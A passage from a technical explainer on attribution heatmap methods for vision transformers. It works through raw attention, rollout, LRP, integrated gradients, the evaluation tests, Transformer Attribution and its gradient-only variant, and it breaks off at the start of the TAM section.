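# Attribution methods for vision transformers: Transformer Attribution, TAM, ViT-CX, MUTEX and MDA

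## Vision transformers, attribution maps and how they are scored

An attribution map scores each patch or pixel of an image by how much it counted towards a chosen class, usually the one the classifier predicted. Researchers draw the map as a heatmap over the image and use it to check what the prediction relied on, since a classifier can reach a correct label from the wrong evidence, such as the grass around a cow. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a standard classifier that reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggested that the training data might have held few black sheep.

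Most older attribution methods suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. In a vision transformer (ViT), every patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on, so the older methods have to be adapted. Methods built or adapted for ViTs include Transformer Attribution, Transition Attention Maps (TAM), ViT-CX, MUTEX and MDA. All five produce the same kind of heatmap, but they differ in where they get the evidence for it.

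### One image through ViT-B/16

The transformer was originally designed for machine translation. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their "Base" model with 16 × 16 pixel patches, ViT-B/16, is a common test bed for attribution methods. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) used it for Transformer Attribution in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and Yuan, Li and colleagues used it for TAM in *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*.

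A vision transformer splits an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. With $P = 16$, a 224 × 224 colour image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, which in the Base model also has length 768. The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It then puts a class token (CLS in most papers), which starts out the same for every image, at the front of the sequence, so 197 tokens enter the first layer.

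There are twelve layers. Each one has two steps, and both work on a normalised copy of the tokens (LN stands for layer normalisation):

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. The MLP is a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units that processes each token separately. Its activation function, GELU, lets some negative values through, which complicates methods that assume positive ones. The "+ z" and "+ z'" terms are residual connections, which add a step's input to its output so that a token can pass through a layer almost unchanged.

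After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the final state of the class token and passes it to a linear classifier, which gives one score per class. It discards the other 196 final vectors. Whatever a patch contributed to the prediction must therefore have reached the class token through attention, either directly or by way of other patches. An attribution method has to trace that contribution back through the layers or estimate each patch's importance without tracing it.

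### What attention weights leave out

Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs twelve attention heads in parallel. From every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length 64, and combines them by the formula that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = A V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, 64. The softmax makes every row of $A$ a set of positive numbers that sum to one. Token $i$'s update is the sum of all the tokens' value vectors, weighted by row $i$. With 197 tokens, each head has 38,809 weights, and the model's 144 heads have about 5.6 million in total for a single image.

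The most obvious attribution map uses only the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer. The row is averaged over the twelve heads, and the class token's weight on itself is dropped. The remaining 196 weights are arranged on the 14 × 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the image size. This map is called raw attention, and it is the baseline that the other methods are meant to improve on.

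A model small enough to work by hand makes the problems easier to see. Let it have two layers and three tokens, the class token and two patches, p1 and p2, with these attention weights (averages over the heads):

| Row | to class token | to p1 | to p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, class token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Earlier layer, class token | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Earlier layer, p1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
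| Earlier layer, p2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last layer needs no rows for p1 and p2, because the classifier does not use their final states. Raw attention gives p1 a score of 0.5 and p2 a score of 0.3.

That ranking can easily be wrong, because the head multiplies each value vector by its weight before summing, so a patch's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. If p1's value vector has length 1 and p2's has length 4, the two patches add vectors of length 0.5 and 1.2 to the sum, and p2 contributes more. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

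This happens in trained models. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured it in BERT, a text transformer with the same twelve layers of twelve heads. Earlier work had reported that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that closes each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors behind those weights were small, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, so the separator contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), though vector lengths typically varied by about 20% above or below their average. These numbers are for text and may not hold for images, but the arithmetic is the same in a ViT.

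Raw attention is also not class-specific. The model computes its attention weights once per image, before the classifier scores any class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". The weights are also never negative, so a patch that counted against the class looks just like one that counted for it. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to these scores. Later methods differ on which other parts of the block should count.

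### Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance

A gradient does depend on the class, because it is the derivative of one class score with respect to some quantity, such as an input pixel or an internal value like an attention weight. It gives the rate at which the score would change if that quantity moved a little, and computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Its weakness, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), is that it measures local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 at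 $x = 1$ and stays there. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have changed the output.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along the whole way from a blank input $x'$, called the baseline, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

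For images, the baseline is usually a black image, and the path brightens it steadily into the input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and each step requires one gradient computation.

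The result still depends on the baseline. The formula gives a black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline, no matter how much the model relied on that pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms, and later work found other sets of axioms that only this formula satisfies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts those results but points out that each fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The axioms make integrated gradients a natural choice within its family, but they do not show that the family is the right one.

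Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does without a path. It starts from the class score at the output and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the share that a unit receives its relevance, and they require the total to stay constant on the way down:

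$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k} R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}$$

This is the conservation rule. It leaves open how a unit should divide its relevance among its inputs, and the basic answer is to divide in proportion to what each input supplied on the way up. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, then

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

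Suppose unit $k$ has relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1. Dividing the relevance in proportion to these contributions gives the inputs 4 and 2. If they had instead contributed 100 and −97, which also sum to 3, their shares would be 200 and −194. These shares still add up to 6, so relevance is conserved, but they are useless. Residual connections cause this sort of problem in transformers.

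Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation does little to constrain an attribution map. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they construct one that conserves the total exactly but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in the image can count against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function in different ways can receive different LRP maps. This is a defect for anyone who wants to know about the function, but less of a problem for someone who wants to know how the network computes it.

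### Attention rollout

Unlike these ideas, attention rollout was made for transformers, and both TAM and Transformer Attribution build on it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to address a problem with raw attention that the value vectors do not account for. A last-layer weight on p1 refers to p1's state at that depth, which by then contains information from all over the input. In the small text model they trained, the class token's attention was almost uniform above the third of six layers.

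Their answer is to follow the weights down to the input. A layer's output is its input plus what attention adds, roughly $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $W$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and $I$, the identity matrix, stands for the residual connection. Halving the sum makes the rows add up to one again. Rollout is the product over all $L$ layers:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

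The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route from an input token to the class token and then adds up the routes.

In the three-token model the last layer's class row (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The earlier layer's rows become (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Patch p1 can reach the class token's final state by three routes: through the class token itself, by staying in place until the last layer, or through p2. Its score is

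$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.33$$

The same sum for the other tokens gives the full class row, (0.4475, 0.33, 0.2225). The value for p1 is now 1.48 times that for p2, down slightly from 1.67 times under raw attention. Nearly half of the total goes to the class token's own starting vector, which is identical for every image and so carries no information about this one. This share is so large because of the identity matrix, without which the row would be (0.19, 0.52, 0.29).

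Chefer and colleagues write rollout with $I + W$, without the halving, and number the layers from the output down. Dropping the halving only doubles each factor, so the row here becomes (1.79, 1.32, 0.89), four times the old numbers in the same proportions. Some variants do change the map. Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of Vision Transformers*, mention taking the minimum or maximum over the heads instead of the mean.

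Abnar and Zuidema tested on text whether rollout tracks importance better than raw attention. Their model, with six layers of eight heads, predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared this with the class token's scores on 2,000 sentences. In the final layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The gain is large, but one noun usually determines the answer in this task. On DistilBERT, a larger model they used to judge the sentiment of sentences, the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 with raw attention to 0.13 with rollout.

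Their paper also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from the class token to each input. It did about as well as rollout in the final layer of the first test (0.70). The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so Chefer and colleagues left it out of their image experiments.

Rollout fixes one fault of raw attention but keeps the others. It ignores value vectors and the MLP, and it counts the residual connection as half of every layer, whatever its actual share. Its map is unsigned and the same for every class. Rollout is still used, however. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a number, and sensibly defines "influence" as what the rollout matrices encode, not what happens to the model's hidden states.

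### The standard tests

Nobody has the correct attribution map for a trained network, so researchers score maps in two indirect ways. One is to remove pixels and see how the model's output changes. This aims to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model used. The other is to compare the map with outlines or boxes that people have drawn.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two best-known tests of the first kind, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the class as it falls. Insertion starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels in the same order while the probability rises. Each score is the area under its curve. Write $x_{-s}$ for the image without its $s$ highest-scoring pixels, $x_{+s}$ for the canvas with only those pixels, and $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$.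 Then

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c(x_{-s}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c(x_{+s})$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. A good map has low deletion and high insertion, and some papers report a single number, insertion minus deletion. $S$ is normally the number of pixels in the image, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

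Suppose the three-token model gives the class a probability of 0.9 for the whole image, 0.7 for p1 alone, 0.3 for p2 alone and 0.1 for an empty canvas. A map that ranks p1 first gets a deletion score of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 and an insertion score of (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8, a difference of 0.6. A map that ranks p2 first gets 0.4 and 0.6, a difference of 0.2. The scores depend only on the ranking, so raw attention and rollout, which both rank p1 first, get the same scores here even though their attribution values differ.

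Removing a pixel means replacing it with some fill, and the choice of fill changes the result. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas a classifier can mistake an oval patch of the picture for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would not remove the information. Other studies fill with black, the mean colour or noise.

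Positive and negative perturbation are similar to deletion and insertion, but they measure accuracy instead of probability. In the version of Chefer and colleagues, positive perturbation masks pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records the model's top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which its first guess is right. A low area under the curve is good, as with deletion. Negative perturbation masks pixels from the lowest score to the highest, so accuracy should hold up for as long as possible and a high area is good. With the same fill, this is insertion in reverse, since an image that has lost its bottom 70% of pixels is the same as a canvas that has gained its top 30%. Both tests can use the map for either the predicted class or the true class, but only methods whose maps differ between classes can benefit from using the true class.

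Small differences in set-up affect the scores. Chefer and colleagues measure the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels erased, while Yuan and colleagues measure it between 0% and 90%. For plain rollout on ViT-B/16, they report positive perturbation scores of 20.05 and 24.10 respectively. The wider range includes the start of the curve, where accuracy is still high, which probably explains part of the gap.

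The pointing game belongs to the second kind of test. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it for convolutional networks. A map scores a hit if its highest-scoring point falls inside a human-drawn box (or, on one dataset, a mask) around an object of the class, and a miss otherwise. The result is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the classes. The game ignores the rest of the map, which makes it easy to run on any method but also rather coarse.

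The segmentation test measures how well the whole map matches a reference outline of the object. Chefer and colleagues ran it on 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories and used three metrics. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map correctly places inside or outside the outline. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the area where the predicted and reference regions overlap by the total area they cover. Both need a cut-off score to decide which pixels count as part of the object. Chefer and colleagues used the map's mean value, while Yuan and colleagues describe a cut-off at 30% of its maximum. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the scores directly, without a cut-off.

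Both tests reward a map for highlighting the object, even if the model used something else to classify the image. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road reflects this model's behaviour accurately but scores lower. The removal tests avoid this problem but have others, because they show the model images unlike any it saw in training.

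Transformer Attribution bases its maps on relevance propagated back through the layers and weighted by gradients. TAM uses attention weights chained from layer to layer and weighted by integrated gradients. ViT-CX uses the change in the class score under masks made from patch embeddings, and MUTEX uses the effect of masks taken from the attention layers. MDA uses the insertion and deletion tests themselves. Neither ViT-CX nor MDA propagates relevance.

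## Transformer Attribution: sending relevance back through every layer

Transformer Attribution keeps the layer-by-layer product of attention rollout but replaces the attention weights with scores that depend on the chosen class and on the rest of the network. Chefer and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021.

Chefer and colleagues criticize attention weights for leaving out the rest of the block and not depending on the class. They also argue that in rollout, contributions that should cancel add up instead, and they observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

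LRP seems like a natural remedy because it starts from one class and passes relevance back through every layer. Voita and colleagues had applied it to a text transformer in 2019, but only to find which heads mattered, and they did not carry relevance back to the input. Doing so is harder because GELU produces negative values, residual connections can make relevance explode, and attention multiplies two activation matrices, which LRP's basic rule does not handle.

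### The relevance pass

The user first picks a class, which need not be the one the model predicted. The relevance at the output is 1 for that class and 0 for all the others. From there the method works backwards with a formula from Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework that justifies LRP by approximating each layer with its first-order expansion. If a layer turns inputs $a_i$ into outputs $z_k$, and each output already has relevance $R_k$, then input $i$ receives

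$$R_i = \sum_k a_i \,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{R_k}{z_k}$$

In a linear layer the derivative is the weight $w_{ik}$, so this is the proportional rule from the previous section, and it has the same weakness when large contributions nearly cancel.

LRP for ReLU networks usually avoids this by counting only positive activations and positive weights. That works badly after a GELU, because a negative activation times a negative weight raises the output just as much as two positive numbers would. Chefer and colleagues therefore look at the sign of the product:

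$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+}\,R_k$$

The superscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an output has inputs 2, −1 and 3 and weights 1, −2 and −1. The three contributions are 2, 2 and −3, which sum to 1. Under the proportional rule, the inputs receive 2, 2 and −3 times the output's relevance. Under the ReLU version, the first input receives all of it. Under the rule of Chefer and colleagues, the first two inputs receive half each and the third receives nothing. This keeps the total relevance the same and prevents any share from exceeding it, but leaves out the input that lowered the output.

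### Additions and matrix products

Residual connections and matrix products have no learned weights of their own. They combine two sets of activations, so relevance has to go to both.

For an addition $u + v$, the Deep Taylor formula gives $u$ the fraction $u/(u+v)$ of the incoming relevance and $v$ the rest. This conserves the total, but the individual shares can become very large. Chefer and colleagues give the example $u = e^a$ and $v = 1 - e^a$, which always sum to 1. With $a = 10$ and an incoming relevance of 1, $u$ receives about 22,026 and $v$ about −22,025. After a few more layers of this, such values would swamp everything else in the map.

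Matrix products break conservation. For a single product $z = uv$, the formula gives $u$ the share $u \cdot v \cdot R/(uv) = R$, and it gives $v$ the same, so the total relevance doubles. Chefer and colleagues prove that the same happens with whole matrices. Every attention layer has two such products, one of queries with keys and one of attention weights with values.

One normalisation deals with both problems. Let $S$ be the total relevance coming in, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the formula assigns to the two operands. Each entry of $u$ then becomes

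$$\bar R^u_i = R^u_i \cdot \frac{S}{S_u}\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}$$

and the entries of $v$ change in the same way. The two new totals add up to $S$, and neither can be negative or larger than $S$ when $S$ is positive, as it is here.

In the example with $a = 10$, the formula gives both operands almost exactly 0.5. The −22,025 has become positive, so a branch that worked against the class now counts in its favour. For a matrix product, the raw totals $S_u$ and $S_v$ are always equal, so the attention weights and the value vectors each get half of the relevance, whatever the image. This keeps the total constant, but the even split is a convention and does not measure how much either operand mattered.

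### From relevance to a map

The relevance pass leaves a score on every attention weight in every layer. Ordinary backpropagation gives a second number for each weight, the gradient of the class score. Transformer Attribution multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+\right], \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

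Here $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads, and layer 1 is nearest the output. The map is the class token's row of $C$, without the class token's own entry, enlarged to image size as with raw attention. It does not use the relevance that reaches the pixels.

The last layer of the three-token model is enough to show the effect of the class. Suppose p1 shows a dog and p2 a cat, and the layer's class row, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), is the average of two heads with rows (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The gradients and relevances below are invented, but the relevances barely differ between the classes, as in the experiments described later.

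| Class | Head | Gradient p1, p2 | Relevance p1, p2 | Product p1, p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 2, −1 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.20, −0.05 |
| Dog | 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Cat | 1 | −1, 1 | 0.09, 0.06 | −0.09, 0.06 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.5, 3 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.03, 0.24 |

For "dog", p1 scores (0.20 + 0.06)/2 = 0.13 and p2 scores (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02. For "cat", p1 scores 0.015 and p2 scores 0.15. Raw attention gives p1 0.5 and p2 0.3 for both classes. The classifier doesn't use the final states of p1 and p2, so no relevance reaches them and their rows in this layer stay equal to those of the identity matrix. In a deeper model, the next matrix in the product would spread these scores over the tokens of the layer below.

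### The experiments of 2021

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and on the smaller segmentation set. They compared it with raw attention, rollout and three other baselines. GradCAM, a method for convolutional networks, weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients; here they used the class token's attention rows in the last layer in place of the feature maps. The LRP baseline carries relevance down to the pixels by the original rules, without the normalisation. Partial LRP, which follows Voita and colleagues, stops at the last layer's attention weights and uses their relevance as the map. They left out methods that mask the input because these needed too much computation, so the results don't include a comparison of Transformer Attribution with ViT-CX or MUTEX.

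The scores below are percentages, and the perturbation scores use maps for the predicted class.

| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| GradCAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
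| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Transformer Attribution came first on all five measures. It led by 4 points on mIoU and 2.6 points on positive perturbation, but by only about one point over rollout on negative perturbation. Plain LRP came last on four of the five. The two methods differ in too many ways to tell from the table which difference caused the gap.

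The perturbation tests are more informative when repeated with maps for the true class. Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 on positive perturbation and from 54.16 to 55.04 on negative. GradCAM, which also uses gradients, gained about half a point on each. LRP went from 41.94 to 41.93 on positive perturbation and stayed at 43.49 on negative, and partial LRP did not change at all. So relevance computed by the original LRP rules hardly depends on the class, even though it starts from a single class at the output. The class-specific part of Transformer Attribution most likely comes from the gradient. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) credits the class-specific maps to the way the method conserves relevance, which fits these numbers poorly.

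The text experiment used BERT and a set of film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified a positive or negative rating. Chefer and colleagues took the 10 highest-scoring tokens, then 20, and so on up to 80. They measured the overlap with the marked passages using F1, which combines precision and recall. Transformer Attribution scored higher than the baselines at every token count.

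They also point out that the test helped partial LRP, a rival method. Annotators had to mark complete sentences, and partial LRP tends to highlight positive and negative words in the same sentence, so it gained from not being class-specific. Rollout mostly highlighted the separator token. Transformer Attribution's maps for the two verdicts highlighted different words, and sometimes different parts of one word. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two halves supported opposite verdicts.

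### What the ablations left out

Chefer and colleagues also tried three reduced versions of the method on images.

| Version | Positive | Negative | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| One layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Most of Transformer Attribution's performance comes from the last layer. Used alone, that layer's map still beats raw attention, partial LRP and GradCAM, which all take their maps from the same layer. Multiplying through the other layers adds between one and two points on each measure. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mostly from combining their version of relevance with the gradients.

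To support that conclusion, the paper would need another ablation that keeps the gradients and removes the relevance. It also doesn't test the method without the normalisation, the part with the most theory behind it.

### The generic method, without LRP

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) supplied the missing comparison a few months later, though its main aim was to introduce a method that covers both self-attention and cross-attention. Transformer Attribution has rules only for self-attention. Many models also use cross-attention, in which tokens from one source attend to tokens from another, such as the words of a question to the regions of an image. Later papers call the new method TransMM, GAE, CheferCAM or CGW2.

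For self-attention, it replaces the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. Since $R + \bar A R = (I + \bar A)R$, the result is a product of $I + \bar A$ factors, as before. On a plain ViT, the only change is dropping LRP.

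In the three-token example, the gradients now multiply the attention weights of the two heads. For "dog", p1 scores (2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3)/2 = 0.85 and p2 scores (0 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.125. For "cat", p1 scores 0.075 and p2 scores 0.8. The scores are larger than before, but the ranking of p1 and p2 within each class is unchanged.

Implementations can differ in whether they remove negative products before or after combining the heads, which matters when the heads disagree. Chefer and colleagues remove them before averaging over the heads. *DEX-AR* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline for models that generate text about images, gives a formula that sums over the heads first and then removes negative values. Under "cat", p1's products are −0.7 in one head and 0.15 in the other, so summing first lowers its score from 0.075 to zero.

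On ViT-B/16 the two methods came out nearly level:

| Test | Transformer Attribution | Generic method |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, predicted class (higher is better) | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| Negative, true class | 55.04 | 55.67 |
| Positive, predicted class (lower is better) | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| Positive, true class | 16.04 | 16.72 |

The generic method does slightly better than Transformer Attribution on negative perturbation and slightly worse on positive perturbation, where both do much better than partial LRP and rollout.

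Chefer and colleagues tested LRP more directly in a second experiment. They ran the generic method with and without LRP on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, using 10,000 questions. They removed image regions in one set of tests and words in the other.

| Test on LXMERT | Generic method | Generic method with LRP | Transformer Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions, negative | 63.24 | 62.41 | 61.46 |
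| Image regions, positive | 51.10 | 51.10 | 52.75 |
| Words, negative | 48.70 | 48.25 | 48.24 |
| Words, positive | 21.61 | 21.68 | 21.68 |

Adding LRP never improved a score and lowered scores by at most 0.8 points. Transformer Attribution does worse on the image regions mainly because it has no proper rule for cross-attention, so LRP doesn't explain this gap.

The same goes for the paper's largest gain, on the object detector DETR. Chefer and colleagues turned attribution maps into outlines of the detected objects, and average precision rose from 7.2 with Transformer Attribution to 13.1 with the new method. They lowered the overlap needed for a match from 0.5 to 0.2 because the baselines were barely better than chance at stricter settings. DETR's decoder relies on cross-attention, so this result supports the new rules for cross-attention.

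They call LRP "unnecessary" even for models with only self-attention, and recommend leaving it out, partly because it needs a custom backward rule for every type of layer. The generic method only has to record the attention weights and their gradients. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-CX*, also describe the LRP weights as unnecessary, and in their tests on ViT-B the two methods' deletion and insertion scores differ by less than 0.01.

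### What this means for the theory

The argument for Transformer Attribution made two demands: that an explanation should take account of the whole network, and that the total relevance should stay constant on the way down. The first survives the loss of LRP quite well, because the gradient already passes through the whole network above each attention weight. It also brings in the value vectors. A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so for class score $y$

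$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot (A_{ij} v_j)$$

The right-hand side is the first-order effect that the vector contributed by token $j$ has on the class score. A small attention weight on a long value vector can therefore get a high attribution score, which raw attention would not show.

Relevance and gradient also overlap more than the first paper suggests. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), which Wolf co-wrote, examines Gradient × Input, a method that scores each unit by its value times its gradient. It shows that this method is equivalent to propagating relevance with the Deep Taylor formula that Transformer Attribution starts from. Without the positive-only rule and the normalisation, the relevance of an attention weight would therefore be $A_{ij}\,\partial y/\partial A_{ij}$, up to a constant factor, which is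 the product the generic method uses. Transformer Attribution would then be multiplying by the gradient a second time, so it is less surprising that removing the relevance worsens the results so little.

There is less support for requiring total relevance to stay constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that relevance propagation for transformers conserves relevance at each layer. This is true of the relevance pass in Transformer Attribution, but later steps produce the final map by multiplying by gradients, discarding negative values and adding identity matrices. The map's scores do not add up to the class score or any other fixed total. Conservation could still have helped indirectly by giving those steps better inputs, but comparisons with the generic method show no consistent benefit.

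They cover a few models and mostly one kind of test, and Transformer Attribution keeps its small lead on positive perturbation, so they do not show that conservation is useless in general. Ali and colleagues returned to LRP with rules that treat the attention weights as constants, and beat the generic method on most of their tasks, though these were mainly text and graph problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) contrasts this approach with AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the softmax. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that on ViT-B the AttnLRP rule locates objects better but conserves much less of the relevance, so conservation and good scores do not always go together.

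Chefer and colleagues did not base their case for the first method on its theory. They wrote that they wanted to avoid disputes over what an explanation is, and that their goal was "to improve the performance on the acceptable benchmarks of the field". By that standard, the generic method is about as good on a ViT and much simpler, so it is reasonable to skip the LRP step for convenience.

Researchers still build on gradient-weighted attention. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) extends a later version of it to models that control robots. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) objects that methods combining gradients with attention often use the gradients only to reweight heads. This criticism doesn't fully apply to the generic method, which multiplies entry by entry and so also changes how tokens rank within a head. A more serious weakness is that each gradient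 is taken at a single point, the finished prediction, where it can be close to zero even for a patch the prediction depended on. Integrated gradients addresses this weakness.

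## Transition Attention Maps: attention as a Markov chain

Transition Attention Maps (TAM) uses integrated gradients only in the last attention layer. From there down to the patches, it chains plain attention weights, much as rollout does. Yuan and colleagues, who presented TAM at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, justified this chaining by treating attention as a Markov chain.

A Markov chain moves randomly among a set of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Its transition matrix contains these probabilities, so no entry is negative and every row sums to one. The softmax gives an attention matrix the same properties. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the tokens as states and use each layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads, as the transition matrix for one step. They blame the poor quality of raw attention maps on a "semantic gap" between the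 top and bottom layers, which they use the chain to bridge.

### From the class token down to the patches

TAM keeps a single row of numbers, the state $s$, with one entry per token. Counting layers from the input, so that layer $B$ is the last, the state starts as the class token's row of attention weights in layer $B$. At each earlier layer, TAM keeps half of the old state and passes the other half through that layer's attention matrix $\hat A$:

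$$s^{(0)} = \hat A^{(B)}_{\text{class}}, \qquad s^{(i)} = \tfrac12\, s^{(i-1)} + \tfrac12\, s^{(i-1)} \hat A^{(B-i)}$$

The half that stays put represents the residual connection. The process can be seen as a random walk in which a walker leaves the class token at the top of the network and moves to another token with a probability equal to the attention weight. At every layer below, the walker moves again or stays with equal probability. The state gives the probability of finding the walker at each token.

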